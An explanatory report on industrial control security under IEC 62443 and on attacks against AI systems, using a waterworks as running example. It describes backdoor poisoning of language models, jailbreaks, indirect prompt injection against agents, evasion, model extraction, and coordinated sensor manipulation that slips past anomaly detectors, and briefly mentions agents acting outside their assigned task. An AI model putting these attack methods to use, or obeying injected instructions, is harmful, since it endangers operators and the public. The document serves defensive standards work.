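Each number in the capability must equal or exceed the number in the same position in the target. Here six of the seven match and the first is one short. A surplus elsewhere would not make up for that shortfall. A controller rated {2, 4, 4, 1, 2, 2, 3} would still fall short on identification, even though its total is 18 and the target's is 17.

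Say the supplier's documents show that the controller meets every level 3 requirement for identification except a second factor for everyone who logs in. One missing requirement is enough to keep the rating at 2. The company could buy a different controller, but it may cost more or not work with the existing pumps. IEC 62443 also lets the company use a compensating countermeasure, which provides the missing protection by other means.

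In this case the integrator installs a gateway computer between the dosing zone and everything else. Anyone reaching the controller over the network must first log in to the gateway with a password and a hardware token, and the firewall blocks all other connections that would let a person log in. The controller is in a locked cabinet so that nobody can bypass the gateway by plugging in a laptop. Operators can stop the pump from a local panel without using the gateway, and the controller continues dosing if the gateway fails. Without these two provisions, the gateway would close the security gap but endanger an essential function.

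After commissioning, the integrator tests the installation, and the achieved vector equals the target, but it may later fall below it. Suppose a pump breaks down one weekend and somebody adds a firewall rule that lets the supplier connect directly to the controller. The achieved level for identification then drops back to 2, even though no component has changed and the supplier's capability statement is still correct. If the rule stays in place, the company's documents will no longer match the plant.

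Compensating measures are common, partly because controllers outlast their suppliers' support. They are also necessary for new products that do only part of a job. The Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP) is an open-source project that provides a Linux-based foundation for industrial products. When CIP assessed its software against Part 4-2, it marked the requirements for protection against malicious code as not applicable at the platform level. Only the company building on the platform knows which programs should run there, so that company has to write its own list of permitted applications. Part 4-2 also requires automated access to audit logs from level 3, and CIP leaves this work to users with a level 3 target. The fact that a product uses an assessed platform therefore doesn't show that it meets either requirement.

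### How a supplier develops a secure product

The capability vector describes a product's features, while Part 4-1 covers how the supplier builds and maintains the product. Part 4-1 contains eight practices: managing the security programme, specifying security requirements, designing securely, implementing securely, testing, handling reported flaws, managing updates, and writing security guidelines for users.

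Much of the design practice depends on a threat model. To make one for the dosing controller, the supplier's engineers would draw the flow of data, such as readings from the probe, dose settings from the operators and software updates from the supplier. They would mark each "trust boundary", where data passes from a less trusted place to a more trusted one, and list how an attacker could exploit the crossing, for example by forging a software update. According to ISAGCA, the supplier must address the problems the model reveals before releasing the product, and must update the model periodically afterwards. To guard against forged software updates, the controller could check a digital signature on each one.

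Programmers then write the code to a secure coding standard, and testers check that the protections work and look for ways around them. After release, the supplier has to investigate reported vulnerabilities and provide updates. Plants may not be able to install an update immediately, because many processes run around the clock and allow only a limited number of patches during operation. A waterworks may have to wait weeks for a planned shutdown and rely on its firewall until then.

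The security guidelines matter because every product relies on assumptions about its surroundings, known in the series as the security context. Niemann's example is a controller in a locked cabinet, where nobody can tamper with its front panel or wiring. If the supplier assumed a locked cabinet but the water company mounts the controller in an open pumping station, the controller loses that protection. The supplier has to document such assumptions, and the owner has to read them.

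IEC 62443 grades this kind of work by maturity. At maturity level 1, a supplier develops products in an ad hoc way, often without documentation. Level 2 requires written policies and trained staff, level 3 requires evidence that the whole organisation follows the processes, and level 4 requires measurements that the supplier uses to improve them. Parts 2-1 and 2-4 also use maturity levels, for owners and service providers respectively. Maturity levels are independent of security levels, so a supplier with excellent processes can sell a simple sensor with a capability level of 1.

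### What is new, and what TC 65 is rewriting

The recent publications mostly concern plants in operation. The second edition of Part 2-1, from 2024, sets out requirements for plant owners and states that old equipment will not be able to meet all of them. Part 2-2, which the IEC published as a Publicly Available Specification, covers the "security protection scheme", the combined technical and organisational measures on a running plant. In December, ISA (2025) announced its own version, a technical report with methods for developing, validating, operating and maintaining the scheme. The scheme helps with the weekend firewall rule because it combines the technical measures with the maturity of the procedures for maintaining them.

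Connected devices that blur the Purdue levels also blur the borders between zones. In Part 1-6, the PAS on such devices, the IEC therefore advises owners to consider virtual as well as physical zones and conduits. If a cloud service calculates the chlorine dose for the waterworks, the owner has to include that service in the risk assessment and settle by contract who secures which part of it.

The parts with the technical requirements are older, dating from 2013 (Part 3-3), 2018 (Part 4-1) and 2019 (Part 4-2). ISAGCA describes the series as having a five-year update cycle, which Part 3-3 has far exceeded. Belliardi lists second editions of all three as in progress, along with a Technical Specification on patch management to replace the current report. The IEC closed the voting and comment period on a draft of Part 4-1 on 12 December 2025. It has also drafted an amendment to align Part 4-2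 with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Part 3-2, on risk assessment, is not on Belliardi's list, so the method for setting targets will probably stay in use after the current technical requirements are replaced.

### Criticisms from practice

Part 3-2 does not prescribe how to calculate risk, so target levels are hard to compare. Two competent teams could assess the same waterworks on different scales, one setting a target of 2 and the other a target of 3, and both could conform to the standard. The IEC explains in its introduction to Part 3-2 that there is "no simple recipe" because every system faces different threats and every organisation has a different tolerance for risk.

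Differences in risk tolerance are a good reason for a chemical plant and a biscuit factory to have different targets, but a less convincing one when two teams disagree about the same facts. The standard defines tolerable risk as the level that the organisation deems acceptable, and adds that it should consider legal requirements. A water company therefore decides how much risk to tolerate and pays for the protection, but its customers are also exposed to that risk. Where the law sets no minimum, Part 3-2 does little to stop an owner from choosing whatever level suits it.

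Some practitioners would prefer a default level. Niemann finds that operators and planners regularly ask which level suits a "normal" plant, and cites several publications that recommend level 2 unless there are special requirements. The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) goes further, arguing that any component needs level 2 for adequate security, even though the standard defines a level 1. The institute created the ISASecure certification programme, so like ISA it has an interest in what buyers demand.

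The technical case for its position is still strong. At level 1, Part 3-3 does not require devices and software processes to identify themselves, so in a dosing zone built to that level, any device that gets onto the network could send commands to the controller. A default weakens the principle that protection should follow from a risk assessment, but an owner who starts at level 2 can still raise the target for the zones that need it, and a small company without a security specialist gets a sensible starting point.

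In Part 1-6 the IEC concedes that many asset owners look at the scope of the series and "wonder where to start". The usual response is to offer more guidance, which is partly why ISAGCA's overview and Part 1-6 exist. Niemann breaks the planning into work packages and names who is responsible for each. Niemann judges the flow chart in Part 3-2 to be more comprehensive than VDI 2182, a German engineering guideline for the same task, but finds that the two generally lead to the same results, except that Part 3-2 adds the target level. A company that already has a good risk analysis may therefore need to add less than it fears.

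In ISAGCA's *IEC Designates ISA/IEC 62443 as a Horizontal Standard*, Eric Cosman of ISA99 said the series had been used successfully in transport, building automation, mining and the manufacture of individual goods, despite a perception that it suits only process industries such as chemicals and refining. Water utilities have also taken an interest. Graham Nasby, a control-system specialist at the water utility of Guelph in Canada, presented the series to the Ontario Waterworks Association (Nasby (2021), *Introducing the ISA / IEC-62443 Series of Cybersecurity Standards*). The IEC's decision to make IEC 62443 a horizontal standard supports Cosman's view that it applies beyond process industries, but it doesn't show that a utility with three technicians can implement the whole series.

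In the table of security levels, attackers' skills, resources and motivation rise together, which was reasonable when knowledge of industrial controllers was rare and took years to acquire. Belliardi lists the use of AI for attacks among the new challenges for industrial security. If an AI model can supply the specialist knowledge, a poorly funded attacker with a mild grudge has the skills of level 3 and the resources of level 2, a combination missing from the table. The risk assessment allows an owner to respond by raising the target level. A team that chose level 2 some years ago because it assumed nobody with the necessary skills would attack a small waterworks should reconsider that assumption.

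## How can AI systems be attacked, and what does ISO/IEC 27090 advise?

Much of IEC 62443 concerns who can access a component and what they may do there. But an attacker may be able to corrupt a trained model without accessing it, for example by publishing a web page that ends up in the training data or sending an email that a language model will read. These attacks are specific to AI because they exploit how a model learns from data and responds to inputs. Ordinary attacks also work, since a model runs on a computer and anyone who steals the administrator's password can delete it.

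The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that publishes technical guidance, keeps a public catalogue of these attacks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, give each attack a number that other documents can cite. They treat predictive AI, such as a fault detector, separately from generative AI, such as a chatbot. The main classes differ in what the attacker alters and when:

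| Attack | What the attacker alters | Stage | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training examples | Training and retraining | The model gets worse in general, or misbehaves in cases the attacker chose |
| Model poisoning | The model itself, or the updates that shape it | Training, or delivery to the user | As for data poisoning |
| Evasion | One input to a finished model | Operation | A wrong output for that input |
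| Extraction | Nothing; the attacker only asks questions | Operation | The attacker obtains a copy of the model or parts of its training data |
| Prompt injection | Text that a language model reads | Operation | The model follows the attacker's instructions |

### Data poisoning and model poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, and spam filters were another early target. Researchers generated spam containing many words common in legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages starts to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, and blocks so much genuine mail that users stop using it.

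The usual protections do little against this. The attacker needs no password, because the filter learns from mail that strangers send. Encryption protects a poisoned message in transit just as it protects any other. There is no faulty code to patch, so someone has to find the bad examples and retrain the filter.

A general loss of accuracy shows up in routine tests. A backdoor is harder to find because the attacker teaches the model to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, such as an odd phrase. The model seems normal to testers who don't know the trigger. The attacker may not have to mislabel any training data. For example, some makers of malware detectors train on files that anyone can submit and label them with antivirus signatures, so an attacker can supply files and let the makers label them.

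Earlier research on language models assumed that a poisoner had to control a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1%. That would make large models fairly safe, because 0.1% of their data is a great deal of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount.

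The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise. The researchers repeated every combination three times, which gave 72 models. To measure success, they added the trigger to 300 test prompts and recorded how much the perplexity of the output rose. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and a rise of 50 already meant noticeable degradation.

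With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's data would have taken about 155,000 such documents. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which would offset the smaller share of poisoned data.

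The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the training data when the team tested two other behaviours. One was switching from English to German after a trigger, in an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. The other was complying with harmful requests, which the researchers taught to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

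The figure of 250 may not apply to every attack or model. Gibberish is simple to teach, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading commercial models. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the German backdoor, faster in some runs than in others for unknown reasons. But a company can no longer assume that a large enough dataset makes poisoned documents harmless, and one person could publish 250 web pages.

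Model poisoning changes the model directly. An attacker could tamper with a model file that others download, or with the updates in federated learning, where many organisations train a shared model on their own data and send in only the changes. Digital signatures and checksums detect changes made to a file after its release, but they don't help if the model was already poisoned when its publisher signed it. They also don't help in federated learning if the attacker is a participant authorised to send updates, which may be the case.

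Defenders can clean the data before training. Vassilev and colleagues describe one method that leaves out any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added. This suits the spam attack but probably not a backdoor, which doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Another approach is to train several models and combine their votes.

### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that the model gets wrong, without altering the model itself. In well-known experiments, researchers altered images so that a model mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign, or a car swerved into the oncoming lane. Knowing the model's inner workings helps but isn't necessary. With recent techniques, an attacker who can only submit inputs and see the answers usually needs fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The attacker can also train a substitute model and develop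 the attack on that, because inputs that fool one model often fool another. Keeping the model secret through encryption and access control therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it, and a system that accepts inputs from the public also has to accept the attacker's.

Real attackers often use cruder methods than researchers do. In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me, which several US states used to check benefit claims, recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool it with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Researchers also studied 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without mathematical optimisation.

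Defences against evasion have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues report that one research team bypassed 10 methods for detecting crafted inputs, and that another circumvented 13 defences. Three approaches have held up better:

- Adversarial training adds attack examples, correctly labelled, to the training data. It is expensive, and the model usually becomes less accurate on ordinary inputs.
- Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most frequent answer. It gives a mathematical guarantee, but only against small changes, and typically for only some of the inputs.
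- Formal verification proves that no small change to an input can alter the output. It works for small networks and scales badly.

A supplier can retrain a model on inputs that fooled it, but this protects only against those inputs and perhaps similar ones, whereas an ordinary software patch can permanently fix a vulnerability. According to Vassilev and colleagues, designing a model that resists evasion and stays accurate is an open problem.

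### Extracting a model or its training data

Attackers can use a model's normal service to extract the model or information about its training data. In model extraction, an attacker sends many inputs, records the outputs and uses them to reconstruct the model or train an imitation, without access to the stored model file. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, which could disclose a patient's diagnosis if the dataset covers a single disease. Reconstruction recovers the training data itself.

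Encryption protects training data on disk, but the model retains traces of that data after training and can reveal them in its plain-text answers. Access control limits who can query the model but does not limit how much its answers reveal to someone with a valid account. A supplier can filter the output but cannot patch a memorised passage out of the model.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) shows that commercial models can leak long passages of their training data. The researchers took starting passages from books they suspected were in the training data, mostly titles that earlier work had found Llama 3.1 70B to have memorised heavily. They counted only long blocks of nearly word-for-word text as extraction, and in some cases they extracted entire books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because they picked books they expected to be extractable, the result can't tell a company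 how much of its own training data would leak.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its owner's instructions, the user's question and any documents as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish commands from other text. Database programmers dealt with a similar weakness, SQL injection, by sending the command and the data separately. Nobody has yet found a separation that works as dependably for language models.

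In direct prompt injection, the user types the manipulative text. Vassilev and colleagues mention a chatbot that refused a forbidden term in plain English but gave the harmful information when an attacker drew the term out of keyboard characters. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read on another person's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the victim never sees them. Conventional controls find nothing wrong with such an email because it may come encrypted, from a genuine account, to a mailbox that the model is allowed to read. They can still limit the damage, for example by denying the model permission to send messages so that it cannot forward the mailbox to anyone.

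*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack 13 leading models working as agents. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios, which involved calling software tools, writing code or operating a computer. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of the time. No model withstood every attack, and success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies.

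A success rate of 0.5% still leaves a substantial risk, because attackers can make many attempts with little effort. If attempts were independent, someone who sent 200 malicious emails to the most resistant model would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The competitors weren't a random sample of attackers, and a strategy that has worked once probably works more often than the average attempt. The suppliers have since released newer models, so the ranking is out of date. The finding that a single strategy can work on different companies' models is more likely to remain true, and He and Zharmagambetov take it as a sign of fundamental weaknesses in how these models follow instructions.

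### What ISO/IEC 27090 contains

According to ISO/IEC, ISO/IEC 27090 aims to help organisations understand the consequences of such attacks. It describes how to detect and mitigate them. The standard applies to companies, public bodies and non-profits of any size that develop or use AI systems, so it covers a water company that buys a model as well as the firm that trained it.

The ISO27001security website's page *ISO/IEC 27090* outlines the standard's contents. Clause 5 covers applying information security to AI, clause 6 covers the types of compromise, and clause 7 covers mitigations. Clause 7 also covers how mitigations interact with the threats and with one another, which is useful because defences have side effects, such as the loss of accuracy from adversarial training. Annex A maps the attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets they affect. Annex B covers AI-specific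 versions of conventional attacks, and Annex C covers federated learning.

The standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data and model poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model theft and prompt injection. Each has about a page describing the attack, its possible effects on the organisation, and ways to detect and mitigate it. That is enough for a manager to learn what data poisoning is and which questions to ask, but an engineer who has to build the defence will need the long bibliography.

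The final draft was titled "Guidance for addressing security threats and compromises to artificial intelligence systems". ISO and the IEC dropped "Guidance for" before publication, but ISO's summary still describes the content as guidance. A contract clause requiring conformity would therefore oblige a supplier to do very little, and an auditor would have nothing to certify. The water company could instead ask its supplier to explain, for each threat, which of the standard's measures it has taken and why it left out the others.

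ISO27001security objects to the emphasis on detection in ISO/IEC 27090 because it could suggest that security controls cannot respond to an undetected attack. This is generally true of active responses, such as shutting a system down, but passive controls work whether or not anyone notices the attack. This is especially relevant to backdoors, which testers may never find. For example, a mechanical limit on a pump still limits the dose if the model controlling the pump has a backdoor.

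### Requirements from ETSI and controls from NIST

ETSI's EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is more binding in form. It contains many "shall" provisions, each addressed to particular roles. Developers create or adapt a model, system operators build it into their own infrastructure, and data custodians control the data it relies on. A water company that buys a model and trains it further on its own readings would hold all three roles.

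Several provisions address the attacks above. Developers who offer access to a model over the internet shall apply controls against attacks through that access, for example a limit on the number of queries, which slows extraction. They shall publish checksums for the model's components so that recipients can detect a replaced file. Developers and operators shall give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, which limits the harm from prompt injection.

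Other provisions are harder to check, such as the one under which developers and operators "shall ensure" that systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial attacks. Defences against evasion have a poor record, so nobody can fully ensure that, and two competent assessors could disagree about whether a given model passes. Elsewhere in the document, ETSI concedes that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever the controls. The usefulness of the broader provisions depends on how well a companion specification, TS 104 216, turns them into conformity tests.

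The requirements first appeared in April 2025 as a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, and went through a three-month approval procedure before becoming EN 304 223. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting one. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes it as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements for the whole life cycle of AI. But only European standards bodies have to adopt it, and a supplier elsewhere has to meet it only if a customer or a law requires it.

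NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, which range from passwords to power cables. An "overlay" selects controls from the catalogue for a particular purpose and adds instructions. In January, NIST (2026) published an outline of the first AI overlay, for predictive models. The method is to match each attack catalogued by Vassilev and colleagues to the controls that counter it, identify the controls that an organisation should already have, and tailor the controls to a use case. One of the two use cases is predictive maintenance, in which a model uses sensor data to estimate when equipment is likely to fail and orders the repair.

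The outline assumes that the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and has implemented the catalogue's baseline for "moderate impact" systems. A large utility may have done so, but for a small one the overlay would be the second step of two. The work is also behind schedule. NIST planned public drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and final versions of all five in 2027. The project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which NIST updated on 20 October, still lists nothing newer than the January outline. (The new name follows an executive order of September 2026 that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in US government usage.)

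A second NIST project, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), is a preliminary draft that organises AI security by the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. It also covers using AI to improve cyber defence.

### One poisoning attack under all three

Suppose the water company uses NIST's example, a model that predicts pump failures from vibration readings. Every month the company retrains the model on the latest readings and repair records. An attacker with access to the repair database adds false entries, marking worn bearings as healthy, until the model ignores the vibrations of a failing pump. Each document deals with the attack differently:

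| | ISO/IEC 27090 | ETSI | NIST outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | Guidance | Requirements and recommendations | Controls that the organisation selects and adapts |
| Before training | Describes the attack and its possible consequences | Protect the data from unauthorised access; check and clean it (both required) | Give each training process its own identity, with access only to the datasets it needs |
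| After training | Explains how to detect and mitigate it | Analyse logs for signs of poisoning (recommended) | Monitor the datasets and the model automatically |
| If it succeeds | Covers consequences | Have a recovery plan (required); be able to restore a known good state (recommended) | Not yet in the outline |

All three combine ordinary security with measures aimed at AI. ETSI is the most useful for this attack because its rule on checking data applies again whenever a developer revises the model in response to feedback or continuous learning, so the company would have to check the repair records every month. But neither ETSI nor NIST defines an adequate check. A test for sudden large changes in the data would probably miss a few false entries a month.

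ETSI also acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned data after training, "if at all". It therefore requires them to document where they got public training data, and recommends recording the web address and date. If a website is found to be poisoned two years later, the developer can check whether it used the site. The rule covers only public data, so it would not apply to the pump records. The company would still be wise to keep a similar log for them, because "a known good state" is of little use if the company doesn't know when the false entries began.

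NIST's outline has the most technical detail and the most gaps. Its control on real-time monitoring mentions poisoning but is labelled only with the attack number for model extraction. An engineer who searched the outline by the number for data poisoning would find the controls on access rights and threat modelling but miss the one on monitoring. Two other controls that would help, on the origin of components and the integrity of information, are so far only names on a list of candidates. Such gaps are normal in a discussion draft, and NIST asked readers to point them out.

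The documents don't share a vocabulary either. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with crafted inputs. This would exclude extraction, in which the attacker manipulates nothing, but Vassilev and colleagues count extraction under adversarial machine learning. Complaints about these differences led to the creation of MOSAIC, a coordination group, in April 2026. According to GlobeNewswire's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), MOSAIC's founders include NIST, the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and OWASP, a non-profit for software security. They plan to agree on definitions of basic terms like "risk", and OWASP has contributed a taxonomy that links terms and controls across standards. The announcement doesn't name ISO, the IEC or ETSI among the founders, so the group may align much of the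 American guidance before it affects the formal standards.

### Is the standard out of date on language models and agents?

SC 27 started work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. While the standard was still a final draft, ISO27001security asked why it focused so narrowly on a few threats when at least some of the later developments were predictable. The objection is weaker for language models than the dates suggest, because the published edition covers prompt injection and output injection, in which the attack passes through the model's output to the next system. The drafters evidently kept adding material after 2022. The older classes of attack also remain relevant. Researchers have studied poisoning for 20 years, and the experiment by Souly and colleagues changed the estimate of how much poison an attacker needs without changing what poisoning is. Guidance that describes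 classes of attack goes out of date more slowly than a list of particular malicious prompts would.

The objection is stronger for agents. No clause or annex title mentions agents, and the only annex about a particular way of building AI covers federated learning. According to ISO27001security's page, the scope leaves out AI systems that attack other AI systems. The critic's complaint about harm to outsiders also matters more for agents. If someone hijacks an agent through an email and uses it against another company, that company would find little help in the standard.

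NIST plans to address these cases in separate documents, including an overlay for single agents and groups of agents, the last volume in its series. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it also plans to update its incident-response guidance. One part would cover attacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, where there may be no attacker. A separate document would offer voluntary principles for incidents in which a highly capable agent, during training or evaluation, acts outside the task its operator set. Participants in the workshop behind these plans warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

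## Does IEC 62443 still work when a component uses machine learning?

Suppose the waterworks adds a machine-learning model to its chlorine dosing. The model estimates the right dose from the flow, the temperature and cloudiness of the raw water, and the chlorine level in the treated water. It learned from five years of logged readings and the doses operators chose. In the first year it only recommends a dose, and an operator decides whether to enter it. In the second year it sends the dose directly to the controller. The controller still runs its hand-written program, which rejects any dose outside a permitted range of, say, 0.8 to 3 milligrams per litre.

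IEC 62443 does not exempt machine learning models. Part 4-2 sorts components into software applications, embedded devices, host devices and network devices. A model would usually be part of a software application, so it has to meet the same technical requirements as any other program in the plant. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment to the European edition of Part 4-2, lists what the supplier should document and what an assessor should check for each requirement. The wording may still change, since the catalogue entry for the IEC amendment gives a publication date of August 2027.

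The seven foundational requirements apply to the model as follows:

| Foundational requirement | What it covers in the model's case | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification and authentication control | The login between the model's server and the controller | Yes |
| 2. Use control | What the model's account may change | Yes, with a gap in logging |
| 3. System integrity | The model's weights, its training data and its readings | Only with a new reading, and not for believable false readings |
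| 4. Data confidentiality | Plant data that the model retains | Partly |
| 5. Restricted data flow | The connection between the model and the dosing zone | Yes |
| 6. Timely response to events | Logs of the model's inputs and outputs | With a new reading |
| 7. Resource availability | Backups, and dosing without the model | Yes |

### Access and data flow

From level 2, CENELEC requires a component to authenticate the other components it communicates with, and to authenticate itself to them. From level 3, each component needs a unique identity. The controller can therefore accept doses from the model's server and refuse them from anything else on the network. Authentication works as well for a model as for a pump, because it doesn't depend on how the server calculates the dose. But it only proves where the dose came from, so an attacker who has made the model calculate a wrong dose doesn't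 need to forge the server's identity.

Use control is also straightforward. In the first year the model's account can read the sensors but change nothing. In the second it can also change the dose, but not the controller's program or the permitted range. The record of who did what is weaker. At every security level, the draft requires a component to be able to establish which person took a particular action, but it extends this requirement to software only at level 4. The dosing zone has a target of 3 for use control, so the requirement would not cover the model. CISA and its partner agencies go further, advising plants to log an AI system's decisions under an identity distinct from ordinary user and machine accounts. The water company would have to put that in its contract with the supplier.

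Restricted data flow suits the first year particularly well. CISA prefers "push-based" designs, in which the plant sends data to the AI system, which has no standing connection back. The dosing zone could send its readings through a one-way link to a server in the office network. The model's recommendation would appear on a screen there, and an operator would type it in. An attacker who took over the model's server could show the operator a bad recommendation but could not reach the controller.

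In the second year the dose has to travel back into the zone, so a one-way link no longer suffices. The company can either move the model into the dosing zone, where the server has to meet the zone's targets, including the 3 for integrity, or keep the model outside and open a conduit that carries a single number to the controller. The second option seems better for a small company, because a firewall rule for one number is much easier to check than a server full of machine-learning libraries. CISA advises limiting this kind of active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

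### Confidentiality, logs and keeping the plant running

The dosing zone has a confidentiality target of only 1, but an outsider can learn much more from five years of readings than from a single one. CISA points out that process readings, which used to be short-lived, may stay in a model for longer. The company could set a higher confidentiality target for the zone where it trains the model, and a contract should prohibit the supplier from using the readings for other customers' models without permission.

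Responding to events depends on logs. Conventional security logs record events such as failed logins and changed settings, but the useful record for the model is the four readings, the recommended dose, the time and the model version. CISA recommends logging all of an AI system's inputs and outputs, and its example of a maintenance model includes a statistical check for unusual predictions. An owner can fit these logs and checks under the existing heading on monitoring, but only by treating an unusual dose as a security event.

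IEC 62443's availability requirements still apply because the standard protects essential functions, and dosing is one. The plant has to keep dosing if the model fails, just as it would if a gateway failed. CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and asking suppliers for the ability to switch AI features off. It also warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant without it. The waterworks could switch the model off for one shift a month so that staff use the fallback before an emergency.

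### Weights and training data

System integrity needs the most reinterpretation. The draft amendment requires integrity checks on stored "software, configuration and other information", and the supplier has to list which information needs them. This clause easily covers the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. From level 2 the component must also check that the weights are authentic, and from level 3 it must automatically report unauthorised changes to them. The only new step is for the supplier to include the weights in its list.

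Training data is harder to protect because it usually sits outside the component, in the historian and in files engineers have exported from it. An owner can run the same integrity checks there, but they only catch changes made after a reading entered the database. They miss readings that were already false when the historian recorded them and attack periods that somebody forgot to label.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the effect of a few such records. They trained 11 anomaly detectors on records of normal operation from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant built for research. They then added attack records to the training data as if these were normal, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the original data, and tested the detectors on clean data. Each detector's F1 score combines missed attacks and false alarms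 in a number from 0 to 1.

With only 1% of randomly chosen attack records added, the best detector's score fell from 0.88 to 0.44. Three others, which judge a reading by comparing it with similar ones, fell from around 0.85 or higher to between 0.3 and 0.4. Adding random noise to some of the normal records did little damage. Four simpler detectors scored lower on clean data, between 0.73 and 0.81, but lost at most 0.07 under any condition. A test on clean data would have led the company to choose one of the fragile detectors.

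The study covers detectors at one plant rather than dosing models, and the contamination was not designed to do the most harm possible. It still suggests that the waterworks should protect its training files about as carefully as the controller's program. The waterworks can do this under the existing clauses by putting the files in a zone with a high integrity target, limiting write access to a few people, and keeping a signed copy of each version used for training.

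### Believable readings that are false

Suppose a storm has made the river cloudy, and the water needs 2.4 milligrams of chlorine per litre. An attacker who controls the model's four sensors replaces their readings with those of a calm summer day, so the model recommends 1.2 milligrams. The water leaves the works poorly disinfected, but the false chlorine reading looks normal.

Every technical control could be working at that moment. The model's server has logged in correctly and its weights match the signed original. Communication integrity checks catch a reading altered on the network, but not a false reading that a tampered sensor sends in the normal way. Input validation, as the draft describes it, checks syntax, length and meaning, such as whether a value is out of range, but all four readings and the dose are in range.

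The closest requirement is "deterministic output". If an attack prevents a component from operating normally, its outputs must go to a predetermined state: unpowered, held at the last good value, or fixed at a preset value. But the supplier defines normal operation, and the model is doing what its supplier designed it to do, so nothing triggers the fallback.

False readings can also mislead conventional control systems. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) describes a simulated attack on fluoride dosing in which falsified control and sensor signals changed the target unnoticed. Machine learning makes the problem worse because nobody can tell from inspecting the model which combinations of readings produce a dangerous dose.

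The obvious remedy is a second model that raises an alarm when the sensor readings are inconsistent with each other. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) examines how well such detectors protect a prediction. The recorded data came from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels and covered 2,205 operating cycles. Four prediction models estimated the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator, and an anomaly detector checked the same channels. The simulated attacker knew both the detector and the prediction models, and could scale and shift the readings of some channels.

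The detector seemed good by the usual measures, raising false alarms on about 3% of normal cycles and catching 82.8% of random changes to a single channel. The researchers then paired groups of one to four channels with each of the four predictions. In 64.7% of these pairings, an attacker controlling the channels could push the prediction in a harmful direction with a small coordinated change that, to a first approximation, left the detector's output unchanged. The detector caught random errors because they disturb the usual relationships between sensors. A coordinated change can preserve the relationships the detector checks while altering those the prediction uses.

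These blind spots are a mathematical property of small changes, and not every one leads to a successful attack. The team therefore ran full attacks too. In 94 of 680 test cases, the attacks turned a correct prediction into a falsely reassuring one, such as reporting a degraded cooler as healthy, without setting off the alarm. The blind spots depended heavily on the detector's design. A version that tracked all 85 features of the data had none, while versions that tracked four or fewer combinations of those features were blind in at least 98.9% of cases. Two neural-network detectors had no perfect blind spots either, but attacks still exposed 24 to 39 vulnerable combinations in each round of testing.

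The attacks could work even without full knowledge. With substitute models trained on as little as 10% of the data, they kept between about a third and all of their median effect. But the attacker still had to control the sensor channels first, and the ordinary requirements of IEC 62443 make that harder. If each sensor in the waterworks authenticates itself and sits in a locked cabinet, an attacker must compromise four sensors separately to falsify four readings.

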